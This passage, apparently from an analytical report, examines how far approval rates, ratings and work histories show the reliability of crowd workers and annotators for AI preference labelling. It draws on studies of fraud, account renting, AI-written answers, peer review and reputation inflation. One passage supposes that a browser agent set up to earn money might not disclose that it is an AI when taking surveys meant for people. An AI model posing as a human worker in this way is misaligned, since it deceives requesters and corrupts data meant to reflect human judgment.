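Wessling, Huber and Netzer found that workers sometimes claimed characteristics they didn't have to qualify for paid studies, and that these impostors could answer the other questions differently from people who qualified. The distortion was substantial when money depended on the claim and disappeared when it didn't. The researchers recommend asking about characteristics before people know that a particular answer leads to paid work, and building a lasting panel of consistent and reliable participants. An AI developer that needs nurses or lawyers to judge answers therefore has reason to keep in touch with people whose expertise it has already checked.

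Workers can also sell their accounts. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes an online black market in accounts on Prolific and on platforms that supply AI training data, including Outlier and CrowdGen. Buyers outside Europe seek European accounts because these give access to better-paid work. A buyer also gets the seller's record and avoids the unpaid tests and low starting pay that a newcomer would face.

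There is no good estimate of how common account renting is among annotators. Help Net Security's *Who's on the other end?* (2026) reports a survey of American gig workers in which about a quarter had rented out an account. The survey covered gig work in general, including deliveries, and came from TransUnion, which sells identity checks.

Account renting weakens the case for permanent pseudonyms. In Friedman and Resnick's scheme, an intermediary makes sure that nobody gets a second pseudonym, but people can still lend out the one they have. A video interview when the account opens doesn't prevent this either, because it only confirms who was present that day. The owner of a rented account still has some reason to care about its record, since a ban would end the rental income. But the owner can't easily watch the person doing the work, and so faces much the same problem of hidden effort as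 the developer.

### Answers written with AI

Even when the right person takes the task, they may have a language model do it. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, made one of the first estimates of how often this happened. In June 2023 they paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 each to summarise medical abstracts, and collected 46 summaries from 44 workers. They checked these with a detector they had trained on human summaries from before ChatGPT and on summaries that ChatGPT wrote for the same task.

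The detector classed 46% of the summaries as AI-written at a 50% confidence threshold and 33% at a 98% threshold. With so few summaries, the true share could have been anywhere between 20% and 61%. Three years later, TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk* repeated the 46% figure as the share of surveyed workers who had relied on AI.

The problem also appeared on Prolific. In July 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues gave 168 people there the same kind of task and estimated that about a third of the summaries were AI-written (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023). They then randomly assigned another 720 people to different instructions and obstacles to using AI. The estimated share was 28% with no restrictions. It fell to 16% when the researchers directly asked people not to use AI and showed them the abstract as an image, so they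 couldn't copy the text.

The AI-written summaries kept more of the essential keywords from the original abstracts than the human ones, 40% against 31%. They were also much more similar to one another, but a requester judging one summary at a time would not have seen this. That requester would have had good reason to approve them, so workers who relied on AI could have built excellent approval records. For a developer who wants human judgments, this is worse than ordinary inflation of approval rates, because rejecting bad work more strictly would not correct it.

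*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports on a five-minute survey about drones and privacy, run on both platforms in July and August 2025. All participants lived in the United States and had an approval rate above 98%, and those on Mechanical Turk also had at least 100 approved tasks. The survey page recorded typing, copying and pasting. Xu and Malkin flagged people who both copied survey text and pasted in outside text, who pasted at least as many times as there were written questions, or who admitted using AI.

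The methods for detecting AI-written answers flagged 8% of the 50 people on Prolific and 84% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk. In the Mechanical Turk group, 41% also had closely related internet addresses, possibly because some people were running several accounts or working together. Nobody in the Prolific group did. The samples are small, and the methods can't prove that any particular answer came from AI, but chance can't plausibly explain a gap this wide. Meeting the same approval threshold did not indicate equally reliable work on the two platforms.

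Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The burden for high quality online data collection lies with researchers*, argue that good results depend on expertise in recruitment and design, and that the platform shouldn't be blamed for bad data. They consider Mechanical Turk suitable for some studies and not others. Xu and Malkin's results suggest that careful design has limits when the pool of workers is poor. When they blocked copying and pasting for another 51 people on Mechanical Turk, 29% gave useless or irrelevant answers. At least 27% may have used AI anyway, some apparently by disabling the code meant to block copying and pasting.

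Xu and Malkin's survey included a multiple-choice question testing whether people had understood a paragraph. Several AI models answered it correctly, but only 67% of the flagged participants did, compared with 91% of the rest. Xu and Malkin suggest that some people used AI for the written answers and clicked through the multiple-choice questions without paying attention. Giving a preference label also takes only a click, so an annotator might be less tempted to use AI for it and more tempted to guess.

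An annotator who asked a chatbot which answer was better would be hard to catch. They would copy the two answers out but have no text to paste back, so Xu and Malkin's pasting rules would miss them. Their labels could match the gold answers and be highly consistent, yet reflect the chatbot's preferences instead of their own. Xu and Malkin found no participants using AI agents that operate a web browser on their own, but they ran their survey before such agents were generally available. When they tested agents themselves, the agents often identified themselves as AI and declined surveys meant for people, but it would be unwise to expect this of an agent that someone has set up to earn money.

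### From attention to judgment

Mechanical Turk's approval rates disappeared with the platform in September 2026, but Prolific still lets researchers filter by approval, and vendors keep their own records. Experience with surveys shows fairly clearly that an approval record can identify people who don't read the question. It is less clear how much identifying them would improve a set of preference labels.

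As a rough calculation, suppose that careful annotators match the developer's preferred answer on 75% of pairs, and that anyone who fails an attention check chooses at random. With the failure rates from the first experiment by Peer and colleagues, low-rated workers would match the preferred answer on about 67% of pairs and high-rated workers on about 74%. That gain is worthwhile but probably an overestimate, since someone who misses one trick question may still read most of the pairs. Removing every careless annotator would raise agreement only to 75%.

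To do better, the developer would need people with better judgment about that kind of answer, or instructions they understand better. None of these studies measured whether an approval rate predicts good judgment or understanding of the instructions. The Crowd Guilds experiment, in which workers reviewed one another, compared approval rates with work quality more directly.

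## Experiments that name workers or change how they are rated

The 2014 experiments by Peer and colleagues couldn't show whether a good record causes careful work or results from it. To find out how being identified affects people's work, researchers have to randomly assign them to work with or without a name or a record.

Let $Y_1$ be the accuracy an annotator would reach with a record at stake, and $Y_0$ the accuracy the same annotator would reach without one. If $R = 1$ marks the people who have a record, the raw gap between the two groups has two parts:

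$$E[Y_1 \mid R{=}1] - E[Y_0 \mid R{=}0] = \underbrace{E[Y_1 - Y_0 \mid R{=}1]}_{\text{effect of the record}} + \underbrace{E[Y_0 \mid R{=}1] - E[Y_0 \mid R{=}0]}_{\text{selection}}$$

Suppose annotators with records match the developer's preferred answer on 74% of pairs, and those without records match it on 67%. If the first group would have matched it on 72% without records, then the records account for two points of the gap and selection for the other five. Nobody can observe that 72%. Random assignment removes the need to, because two large groups assigned at random would do about as well as each other without records, so selection would account for almost none of the gap between them.

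Experiments that assign workers at random measure the effects of incentives, feedback and practice, but not how much a developer gains from hiring better people. That gain comes from differences between workers, which random assignment evens out across groups. The experiments are also short. A record that lasts two weeks has little effect on a worker's future income, so it may influence effort less than a record in a steady job would.

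### Working with a named partner

Huang and Fu (2013), in *Don't hide in the crowd!*, paired up otherwise anonymous online workers and asked them to share details such as their name and nationality with their partner. Workers performed significantly better when they did. Huang and Fu also varied whether pay depended on a worker's own work, the pair's joint result, or how far the worker outperformed their partner.

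Joint pay gives each person a reason to leave the effort to the other, which psychologists call social loafing. Suppose extra care takes time worth 70 cents to a worker and adds $1 to the pair's earnings. The pair gains 30 cents, but the careful worker receives only half the dollar and ends up 20 cents worse off. Huang and Fu found that sharing personal details could offset social loafing, which they attribute to workers becoming more accountable to their teammates. In the competition, sharing these details strengthened people's motivation to outperform their opponent.

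This kind of accountability doesn't depend on future work, because a worker who would be embarrassed to let a named partner down has a reason to take care even if the job ends today. But both explanations require a partner whose pay is tied to the worker's own, and annotators who compare answers alone for a fixed rate have no teammate or opponent. Telling a partner your name also doesn't create a work history, so the experiment provides evidence about naming workers but little about keeping lasting records of their work.

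Huang and Fu call this sharing of details social transparency. In their survey of the field, *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing*, Daniel and colleagues (2018) use the term more broadly, to include workers seeing one another's comments and completed tasks. They suggest that social transparency builds trust between workers and may eventually improve the quality of the work.

*Motivating crowds using social facilitation and social transparency* (Huang and Fu, 2013) reports a smaller experiment that measured how many labels workers gave to images. Workers produced more labels when they could compare their own with another worker's, and more still when the two shared personal details. Extra labels are useful when an image can have any number of them. But a preference label is a single choice, so extra effort would have to go into closer reading, which a label count can't measure.

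Workers can also learn about their colleagues without learning who they are. *Workflow transparency in a microtask marketplace* (2012) reports three experiments on Mechanical Turk in which some workers saw a written description, a diagram or both, showing how their task fitted into a sequence that other people would continue. A control group saw neither. The researchers thought this information might motivate people or encourage them to leave the effort to others.

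Information about colleagues increased volunteering only marginally when the task was to identify charities. It significantly increased both volunteering and quality in a second experiment, where people identified businesses. The results were weaker in a third experiment, which used less experienced workers. The benefit therefore seems to vary with the task and the workers, and a developer shouldn't count on it when hiring newcomers.

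### Workers who review one another

*Crowd Guilds* (Whiting, Gamage and colleagues, 2016) tested almost the reverse arrangement, in which workers had a public record but reviewers didn't know whose work they were judging. The name refers to the medieval guilds that certified their own members' skill. The researchers recruited 300 workers from Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned each to a guild group or a control group. They posted tasks to both groups every day for two weeks on Daemo, an open-source crowdsourcing platform.

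Both groups could earn money by reviewing their peers' work. The software picked submissions at random, and neither the reviewer nor the worker knew who the other was. The reviewer scored each submission on a four-point scale and suggested improvements. In the control group, workers never saw their reviews, and the scores had no consequences. In the guild group, workers received their reviews, and the scores moved them up or down through public levels. Daemo recommended higher pay for tasks aimed at higher levels.

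A guild member's level depended on the average of their last ten reviews, and the count restarted after every change of level, so early mistakes and successes stopped mattering. This avoids the problem in Holmström's model, where each new result matters less as the record grows. Reviewers normally came from the level above the worker, and other members rated the reviews. After two weeks, 151 workers were at Level 1, 30 at Level 2, 13 at Level 3 and two at Level 4.

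Reviewers became stricter when their scores had consequences. The average score was 2.5 in the guild group and 3.0 in the control group (p < 0.001). Guild reviewers judged promoted workers by the standard of their new level, which may explain some of the difference, but most workers never left Level 1.

Strict reviewers aren't necessarily accurate. One guild member complained that people were being "overly judgmental" to show that they deserved their place at Level 2. Whiting and colleagues compared peer scores with each worker's accuracy on gold questions mixed into the work. The correlation was 0.36 in the guild group, which was statistically significant (p < 0.001), and 0.18 in the control group, which was not (p = 0.09). They take this as support for the view that guilds produce more accurate ratings.

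That inference needs a test of the difference between the two correlations, which the paper doesn't report. The standard method is Fisher's transformation, which converts each correlation into a value whose sampling error depends only on the size of the group:

$$z = \frac{\operatorname{artanh}(0.36) - \operatorname{artanh}(0.18)}{\sqrt{\dfrac{1}{n_1 - 3} + \dfrac{1}{n_2 - 3}}}$$

The numerator is 0.377 minus 0.182, or 0.195. With 150 workers in each group, $z$ is 1.67 and p is about 0.09. The groups may have been smaller, though. The paper reports 196 workers across the guild's levels but elsewhere gives the guild's size as 104, and the p-value for the control group implies that it had about 90 workers. With groups of 104 and 90, p rises to about 0.18. The guild may well have made ratings more accurate, but the experiment was too small to show that it did.

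Whiting and colleagues also tried to predict the accuracy of workers in both groups from several measures at once. An extra point on the four-point peer scale was associated with about four more points of accuracy (p = 0.004). Neither a worker's approval rate on Mechanical Turk (p = 0.55) nor number of accepted tasks (p = 0.83) was a significant predictor. The approval rate result fits the other evidence that these rates are inflated.

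Peer scores were the better predictor of workers' accuracy, but still a poor one. The model's adjusted R², the share of the variation in accuracy it explains after correcting for the number of predictors, was only 0.038. A developer who used all these measures to guess each worker's accuracy would make errors only about 2% smaller than one who guessed the average for everyone.

### Did the guild improve the work?

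In the same model, the guild group is an estimated three points more accurate (p = 0.07). The 95% confidence interval runs from slightly below zero to a little over six points, so the result appears compatible with either no benefit or a substantial one.

Even the three-point estimate is probably too generous. The model compares guild and control workers who received the same average peer score. But guild reviewers were stricter, so a guild worker with a score of 2.5 was probably better than a control worker with the same score. The model attributes that difference to the guild. A rough correction multiplies the half-point gap in average scores by the four points of accuracy that go with each point of score:

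$$3.00 + 4.08 \times (2.5 - 3.0) \approx 1.0$$

This suggests that the average guild worker was about one point more accurate than the average control worker. The calculation ignores differences between the groups on the model's other measures, but it shows there is little evidence that the guild improved the work.

Even a firmer result would have had more than one possible explanation, because guild workers received advice as well as a public level. The survey by Daniel and colleagues cites evidence that feedback from requesters improves the quality of work, and that reviewing other people's work makes the reviewer better at the task. Both groups did reviews, so any benefit from reviewing should have been similar, but only the guild group could learn from the comments it received.

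Whiting and colleagues suggest that ratings improved because reviewers took them more seriously when the ratings determined other members' levels. They point out that neither activity on the platform's forum nor how useful workers found the feedback predicted accuracy, but this was accuracy in doing the tasks, not in judging other people's work. The explanation is plausible, given how much stricter the guild's reviewers were, but the experiment didn't isolate it.

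### Giving raters a stake in their own ratings

Honest ratings of workers mostly benefit other requesters. In *Boomerang*, Gaikwad, Morina and colleagues (2019) describe a system that changes this by making requesters bear the consequences of their own ratings. They built it on Daemo too, and first presented it in 2016.

In Boomerang, requesters rate workers as below, meeting or above expectations. When a requester posts a new project, the workers that requester rated highest see it first. The next group gets access once the number of tasks finished in the latest time window falls to a set fraction, such as 0.3, of the number finished in the busiest window since the project last opened to more people. For example, if the first group finished 40 tasks in its busiest window, the project would open to others after a window with 12 or fewer. For workers the requester has never rated, the system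 uses their average rating from other requesters.

A requester who gives a weak worker top marks will therefore probably get that worker again. Similarly, workers see tasks from the requesters they rated highly at the top of their list. Boomerang also shows workers how often each requester rejects submissions from people with ratings like theirs. Requesters who accept everything may attract careless workers, and those who reject too much may drive away good ones.

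To test the ratings, Gaikwad and colleagues asked 35 experienced requesters to judge work that had already been submitted for three tasks, such as summarising a video. Some requesters used an ordinary rating system, and the rest used Boomerang. The researchers simulated early access by making top-rated workers twice as likely as usual to appear in the requester's next task, and bottom-rated workers half as likely. Giving a weak worker an undeserved top rating instead of an honest bottom rating therefore made that worker four times as likely to return.

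The requesters then made ten private choices, each time picking the best of three workers, with no consequences for anyone. The researchers counted how many of these choices the earlier ratings predicted, giving partial credit for ties. In a similar experiment, 42 workers rated seven requesters and then chose between them. Another 12 requesters accepted or rejected answers that the researchers had already marked as right or wrong.

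| Participants | Measure | Ordinary system | Boomerang |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 requesters | Private choices predicted, out of 10 | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 35 requesters | Top ratings given, out of 21 | 15.2 | 8.7 |
| 42 workers | Private choices predicted, out of 10 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| 42 workers | Top ratings given, out of 7 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 12 requesters | Correct decisions to accept or reject | 66% | 78% |

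Identical ratings for everyone would predict 3.3 of the ten choices. Requesters' ratings under the ordinary system predicted only slightly more, because requesters gave most workers the top rating. Boomerang roughly doubled the margin over guessing for both requesters and workers. However, requesters using Boomerang saw more work from people they had already rated highly, so they may have had more evidence about those workers when they made their private choices.

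The result for accepting and rejecting work is less certain because it comes from 12 people and barely reaches statistical significance. If it is correct, showing workers these rejection rates could make approval rates more informative.

But stricter requesters may have trouble finding workers. In the last experiment, Gaikwad and colleagues gave 40 people 15 minutes to earn as much as they could. The workers knew they would receive a bonus only for work the requester accepted, and each requester had a randomly assigned low, medium or high rejection rate. Of the 180 tasks completed, 75% were for requesters who rejected no more than 3% of submissions, and 14% were for those who rejected 40 to 60%. An annotation vendor that starts rejecting more labels could lose careful annotators along with careless ones, particularly if annotators think its decisions are unpredictable.

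These experiments show that people give more honest ratings when they have a stake in them. This could help a developer assign tasks even if annotators' effort stayed the same, as in Tarable and colleagues' model. None of the experiments measured whether Boomerang made people do better work. It might, because early access to tasks is worth money and gives workers more to lose from a bad rating.

### When the work is a matter of opinion

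The private choices in Boomerang resemble preference labels, because participants compared several options and picked the one they thought was best. Gaikwad and colleagues made the same choices without seeing the participants' answers. They agreed with participants 62% of the time in one condition and 65% in the other, while random guessing would give 33%. Reasonable people evidently differed about which worker or requester was best.

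But Gaikwad and colleagues used these choices as the standard for judging the ratings. They deliberately attached no consequences to the choices and checked that the two groups chose in much the same way. The experiments therefore don't test whether people make better subjective comparisons when their record is at stake. Crowd Guilds doesn't test this either, because it measured accuracy with questions that had known answers.

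Peer review would be harder to apply to preference labels than to Crowd Guilds' tasks. A reviewer who sees only which answer an annotator chose can do little more than check whether they would have chosen the same one. Suppose the annotator and the reviewer are both careful, and each has a 70% chance of preferring answer A on any given pair. They will disagree 42% of the time. Crowd Guilds used ten reviews to set a guild member's level. A rule that demoted annotators for at least six disagreements in ten reviews would demote about 20% of careful annotators and only 38% of those who chose by flipping a coin.

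Like any reward for agreement, it would also encourage annotators to guess what their seniors prefer. Asking annotators to write a short reason for each choice might help, because a reviewer could then recognise careful reading even when they disagreed with the choice. Writing reasons would take more time, and annotators could have a chatbot do it.

Boomerang has a different drawback for preference work. If a developer's staff received most of their labels from annotators they had rated highly, they would have good reason to give careless annotators low ratings, but they might also favour annotators who share their tastes. That would be a serious problem if the annotators were supposed to represent the public.

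## What online labour markets show about work histories

The Crowd Guilds experiment lasted two weeks, while freelance marketplaces have rated workers for a decade or more, long enough to show what happens to work histories once people's income depends on them. Research on these markets covers real hiring and pay but seldom accuracy, because marketplaces record clients' opinions of the work and usually have no correct answer to compare the work with.

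### Rising ratings

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2022) examined five online marketplaces and found that average ratings had risen substantially in all of them. Two are markets for remote work, and the other three cover home rentals, short-term rentals of another durable asset, and services.

The study's most detailed data come from one of the labour markets, where employers rate workers from one to five stars. The average rating rose from 3.74 at the start of 2007 to 4.85 in May 2016. Over the same period, the share of contracts earning five stars rose from a third to 85%, and the share earning three or fewer fell from nearly 30% to almost none.

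Ratings may have risen because employers became happier, either because workers improved or because the site matched people better. Or employers may have started giving more stars for the same satisfaction, which is reputation inflation. Distinguishing the two requires a second measure of satisfaction that inflates less. Filippas and colleagues used the comments employers wrote alongside their ratings. The site didn't show these comments when employers first screened candidates, and nobody could average them, so a critical comment did a worker less harm than a low score.

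In the 2019 working paper, Filippas and colleagues trained a model to predict the star rating from the words of the comment, using 1,492 comments from the earliest quarter of their data. They then applied it to everything that employers wrote later. With constant standards, the predicted ratings should have kept pace with the real ones. The real average rose from 3.96 to 4.86, but the predicted average reached only 4.25. The share of the rise due to inflation is then

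$$\frac{4.86 - 4.25}{4.86 - 3.96} \approx 68\%$$

Training the model on 10,555 comments from a later period gave a share of 57%. The researchers also found 7,300 pairs of identical sentences in comments from 2008 and 2015. The same sentence came with a rating 0.11 stars higher in 2015, while the overall average had risen by 0.21 stars, which puts the share at 52%. Filippas and colleagues report in a 2020 version of the paper that employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

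An earlier paper from the same project, *Reputation in the Long-Run* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2017), put inflation's share of the rise at 35 to 45% or more. The 2020 version puts it above 50%, and the abstract of the published article describes it only as "much of" the rise. If the comments became more generous too, all these figures are too low. They could also be too high, because a model is trained on a small set of early comments and its predictions may drift towards the early average when the wording is unfamiliar. Comparing identical sentences avoids this second problem, so "about half" is a reasonable reading of the evidence.

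Even without inflation, these ratings would be a loose guide to the quality of someone's work. The site combined six scores, with skills and quality of work counting for 20% each, and availability, keeping to schedule, communication and cooperation counting for 15% each. An annotator who earned five stars for each of the last four but only three stars each for skills and quality would have a rating of 4.2.

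### What employers said in private

In April 2013 the marketplace started asking employers whether they would hire the worker again for a similar project, and promised not to show the answer to the worker or other employers. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", while fewer than 4% gave three stars or less in public. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28% still gave four stars or more. Employers who were satisfied in private almost never gave bad public ratings.

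From June 2014, the private question used a scale from 0 to 10. Over the following months, private scores fell while public ratings for the same contracts rose, so rising satisfaction can't easily explain the higher public ratings.

In March 2015, the marketplace announced that it would show each worker's average private score on their profile. It updated the average only after five new scores, so that workers couldn't tell who had given which score. Private scores began to climb immediately, although the tone of the written comments hardly changed. Filippas and colleagues calculated that, at the pace of the first months, the average would reach the top of the scale in about seven years.

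Employers became more generous as soon as their scores could affect a worker's prospects, even though workers could hardly retaliate against an employer they couldn't identify. Filippas and colleagues take this as evidence that employers felt guilty about harming workers. They also cite research on Airbnb, where hiding each side's review until both were in reduced the share of five-star ratings by only 1.5 percentage points. Fear of retaliation therefore seems to explain little of the generosity. However, 20% of employers in the marketplace's own survey said they had felt pushed to leave better feedback.

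Their model puts this in terms of costs. An employer who received bad work gets a benefit $b$ from reporting it truthfully. The report lowers the worker's future pay by $\Delta w$, and the employer feels a fraction $c$ of that loss, through guilt or through the worker's complaints. The employer hides the bad work when

$$b \le c\,\Delta w$$

Suppose a job done well is worth $100 and a job done badly is worth nothing. Half of workers do the job well 90% of the time, and the other half 60% of the time. Employers see each worker's latest rating and pay what they expect the work to be worth.

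| Share of bad work that employers report | Chance that a worker with a good rating is one of the better half | Pay after a good rating | Pay after a bad rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60% | $78 | $66 |
| Half | 54% | $76 | $66 |
| Almost none | 50% | $75 | $66 |

If all employers rate honestly, a bad rating costs the worker $12. An employer who feels a tenth of that cost loses $1.20 by giving a bad rating, and will hide bad work unless honesty is worth more than that to them. As more employers do this, a good rating becomes less informative, until a worker with one is no more likely than anyone else to be in the better half.

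Filippas and colleagues argue that ratings keep rising because a given low score does more harm as high scores spread. Their model doesn't fully match this explanation. It has only two possible ratings, so as high scores spread, a good rating is worth less and the harm from a bad one shrinks, from $12 to $9 in this example. Their argument is more convincing on a five-star scale. Four stars was above average at the start of 2007 but far below average in 2016, so a rating that an employer could have given in good conscience in 2007 could have damaged a worker's livelihood in 2016.

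A manager at an annotation vendor faces much the same pressure if a low score can end an annotator's contract. Accuracy on gold questions is less exposed to this pressure, because software can calculate it and nobody has to feel guilty about giving a low score. A developer could also ask its staff for candid opinions of annotators and promise not to act on them, but then those opinions would give annotators no reason to work harder.

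Other remedies change the rater's incentives. Boomerang, for example, sends raters more work from the people they rated highly. The US Army instead lets senior officers give the top mark, "most qualified", to no more than half of the people they evaluate. A vendor that copied this rule would have to give at least half of its team a lower mark, even if everyone on it were excellent.

### The cold-start problem

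In the cold-start problem, clients pass over newcomers because they have no ratings, so newcomers never earn any. Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, explains that the first employer to hire a newcomer pays to find out how good that person is, but if the result is public, the worker benefits because they can get better offers elsewhere. Employers will therefore try too few newcomers unless newcomers can compensate them.

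Suppose a developer can hire an established annotator who matches its preferred answer on 75% of pairs. Half of newcomers would match it on 80% and the other half on 60%, but nobody knows which are which. A newcomer would match it on 70% on average, so a developer that needs a single batch will choose the established annotator.

A developer with more work to offer has a reason to try newcomers. On average, a newcomer given 100 pairs supplies five fewer correct labels than the established annotator would. But the newcomer has an even chance of being one of the better ones, who would supply five more correct labels per hundred than the established annotator. Leaving aside the cost of checking, the trial produces a net gain in correct labels if the developer expects to give a successful newcomer more than 200 further pairs. If the newcomer takes a good public record to a competitor straight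 after the trial, the developer loses the five labels and gets no later benefit.

Pallais tested the value of a first job on oDesk (now Upwork) by hiring 952 randomly chosen workers and publishing either a detailed or a coarse evaluation of each. Being hired and receiving a more detailed evaluation each substantially improved workers' later employment.

Because Pallais chose the workers at random, selection can't explain these results. Practice could explain part of the benefit of being hired, but not the added benefit of a detailed evaluation, because workers who received coarse evaluations had also done a job. Information about a worker is therefore valuable apart from any benefit of practice, and a score alone omits much of that information. For an annotator, a useful evaluation might give separate results for factual questions, code and tone.

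Later employment is only an indirect sign of ability, since it depends on what employers believe. A vendor can measure ability more directly by testing newcomers on gold questions before it uses their labels. If it keeps the results private, it gets more of the benefit of the trial than Pallais's employers could. When the test is unpaid, newcomers bear much of the cost, which may keep out capable people who are short of money, as Friedman and Resnick's entry fee would.

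### From transcription to preference labels

An annotator who is new to preference labelling may have years of experience in other kinds of work. In *Reputation Transferability in Online Labor Markets*, Kokkodis and Ipeirotis (2016) found that reputation scores can predict future performance better when they account for the category of job in which a worker earned them. A single average, by contrast, treats a five-star rating for data entry as equally good evidence of skill in data entry and in web design.

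Transcription rewards patience, attention and careful typing, and it usually has a right answer. An annotator with an excellent record in transcription can use the same patience and attention to compare two explanations of a tax rule, but also needs to understand tax and to judge what a confused reader would find clear.

The value of the old record depends on $\rho$, the correlation between people's accuracy at transcription and their accuracy at preference labelling. If the relationship is roughly linear, even a perfectly measured transcription record removes only a share $\rho^2$ of the uncertainty (measured as variance) about how well someone will do at the new task. A test of $n$ gold questions drawn from the new task removes a share of roughly

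$$\frac{n}{n + p(1-p)/s^2}$$

where $p$ is annotators' average accuracy and $s$ is the standard deviation of accuracy between annotators. If $p$ is 75% and $s$ is five percentage points, the share is $n/(n+75)$.

If the correlation is 0.3, the transcription record removes 9% of the uncertainty, and a developer could learn as much from seven gold questions. If it is 0.6, the record removes 36%, which is equivalent to about 42 gold questions. These correlations are only illustrations, but they suggest that a short test on the actual task is often more informative than a long history on a different task. The history may still help to rule out people who don't read instructions, as approval rates did in the early surveys on Mechanical Turk.

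Preference labelling is itself a mixture of tasks. Someone who reliably spots errors in computer code may be a poor judge of condolence letters. A developer could keep a separate record for each subject, but each accuracy estimate would then be less certain because it would rest on fewer answers. An annotator who has answered 200 gold questions across ten subjects averages only 20 per subject. A sensible compromise is to start from the annotator's overall accuracy and adjust it for each subject as evidence accumulates, giving more weight to results from related subjects.

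### Taking ratings to another platform

Clients are also cautious about ratings from other platforms. In an experiment on crowd work, Corten, Kas and colleagues (2023, *The role of contextual and contentual signals for online trust*) found that imported ratings can increase trust in a worker, though possibly only when the earlier job was of the same type and the worker has no ratings on the new platform. In an online experiment with 239 participants, Tran Nhat, Thäter and Teubner (2024, *The duality of reputation portability*) found that a larger number of imported ratings increased demand for a worker, but by less than ratings earned on the site itself.

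Both experiments measured how clients respond to imported ratings. They did not measure how well those ratings predict the quality of the work, which determines whether clients are right to discount them. Given how much standards can drift, some discount seems wise, because four and a half stars from a strict platform could be a better sign than five from a lenient one.

The European Union's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) gives people who work through digital labour platforms the right to take with them the personal data that the platforms' automated systems hold about their work, including ratings and reviews. Platforms must provide free tools for this and send the data directly to a third party if the worker asks. The directive also requires platforms to tell workers about automated systems that monitor or evaluate them, and requires humans to make any decision to suspend or close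 an account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write these rules into national law.

The directive covers both online and in-person work, so it could apply to annotation platforms with workers in the EU. An annotator's accuracy on gold questions seems to be the kind of data it was meant to cover. But another vendor doesn't have to take that data into account, and may be unable to interpret it without knowing how hard the questions were.

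Annotators could use a portable record with several vendors, which would make a good record more valuable and should strengthen the incentive to work carefully. Portability would do less to deter bad work, because annotators have a right to take their records with them but no duty to, so those with poor records can start again as newcomers. Portability could also make the cold-start problem worse, since a vendor gains less from paying to test new annotators if those who do well can show the results to its rivals.

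### Workers choose requesters too

Annotators with good records have some choice about whom to work for, so a developer's reputation may affect who works for it. Benson, Sojourner and Umyarov (2020), in *Can Reputation Discipline the Gig Economy?*, studied this on Mechanical Turk, where a requester could reject work and keep it without paying. Workers couldn't appeal, and their main protection was reviews of requesters on Turkopticon.

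In a model that mirrors the annotator's choice between care and shortcuts, Benson and colleagues worked out when a requester has reason to pay honestly. The requester promises a wage $w$ for work worth $y$. Refusing to pay gains it the whole of $y$ once, but drives away workers who learn about it. If $m$ is the share of workers who know the requester's history, and $\delta$ is how much it values the next period relative to the present one, it does better to keep paying when

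$$\frac{m(y-w)}{1-\delta} \ge y$$

Suppose the work is worth $1, the wage is 60 cents and $\delta$ is 0.9. Paying honestly is then worthwhile for a requester if at least a quarter of workers know the requester's history. When Benson and colleagues asked 100 workers how they decided whether to accept tasks from an unfamiliar requester, 55 mentioned Turkopticon without prompting.

To measure what a good reputation is worth, the researchers created 36 requester accounts. They posted 8 to 12 good reviews for each of 12 accounts, posted the same number of bad reviews for each of another 12, and left the rest without reviews. For three days they offered workers 20 cents to list the alcoholic drinks on a grocery receipt, switching accounts every hour. On the third afternoon a worker noticed how similar the accounts were and warned others on Reddit that the reviews looked fake. Leaving out the final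 hours didn't change the overall result.

Requesters with good reviews received work about 50% faster than those with no reviews and about twice as fast as those with bad reviews. The researchers estimated that a requester with no reviews would have had to pay 37 cents, and one with bad reviews 59 cents, to attract workers as quickly as a well-reviewed requester paying 20 cents.

Between 61 and 63% of submissions were free of errors, whether the requester had good reviews, bad reviews or none. Workers spent longer on tasks from well-reviewed requesters (136 seconds, compared with 121 for those with bad reviews and 113 for those without reviews), but they didn't make detectably fewer mistakes. With about 1,640 submissions in total, the experiment could have missed a difference of a few percentage points. Still, the results suggest that workers who checked reviews were not much more accurate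 than those who didn't, at least at reading receipts.

Workers who checked the reviews did benefit. In a second experiment, one research assistant picked tasks from requesters with good, bad or no reviews, and another did the tasks without knowing how the requesters were reviewed. The advertised pay was similar, but the well-reviewed requesters paid 40% more per hour than the badly reviewed ones, because their tasks took less time and they rejected fewer submissions. The reviews were therefore informative, even though anonymous volunteers wrote them and had a selfish reason to keep the best requesters secret.

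Benson and colleagues also studied periods when Turkopticon was down. Workers did much less work for good requesters who had posted few tasks before, and switched to good requesters they were more likely to know already. Requesters with bad reviews saw little change, presumably because their workers hadn't been reading reviews. By the same logic, a small developer that treats annotators well has more to gain from public reviews than a famous one that does the same.

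A faster supply of workers leads to better labels only if the developer makes use of it, for example by hiring more selectively. If twice as many people apply and their accuracy has a standard deviation of five percentage points, hiring the better half would raise average accuracy by four points with a perfect test, and by two points with a test whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with accuracy.

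Another option is to collect more labels for each item. In the receipt task, workers recorded each drink correctly 89% of the time. Benson and colleagues calculated that asking two workers, and a third if they disagreed, would raise this to 96.6%. A well-reviewed requester could lower the pay per task enough to cover the extra answers and still finish sooner than a requester with no reviews, but the lower pay might eventually damage its reputation.

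For preference labels, the same procedure would raise accuracy from 75% to about 84% if annotators made their mistakes independently. Mistakes on a receipt are often slips, which a second reader is unlikely to repeat. But annotators who all favour the longer answer will make the same mistake on the same pair, and a third label from one of them won't correct it.

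## How AI developers chose their annotators and what they found

Comparing two chatbot replies often has no right answer, unlike listing the drinks on a receipt. The most direct evidence on preference labels comes from AI developers, who between 2019 and 2022 published fairly full accounts of whom they hired and how often those people agreed with the researchers. None of them set out to test the value of a reputation, and they changed several things from one project to the next.

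### Two attempts at summarisation

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI project that trained a language model to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, and to continue passages of fiction in a happy or vivid style. Scale AI supplied the annotators, who picked the best of four outputs.

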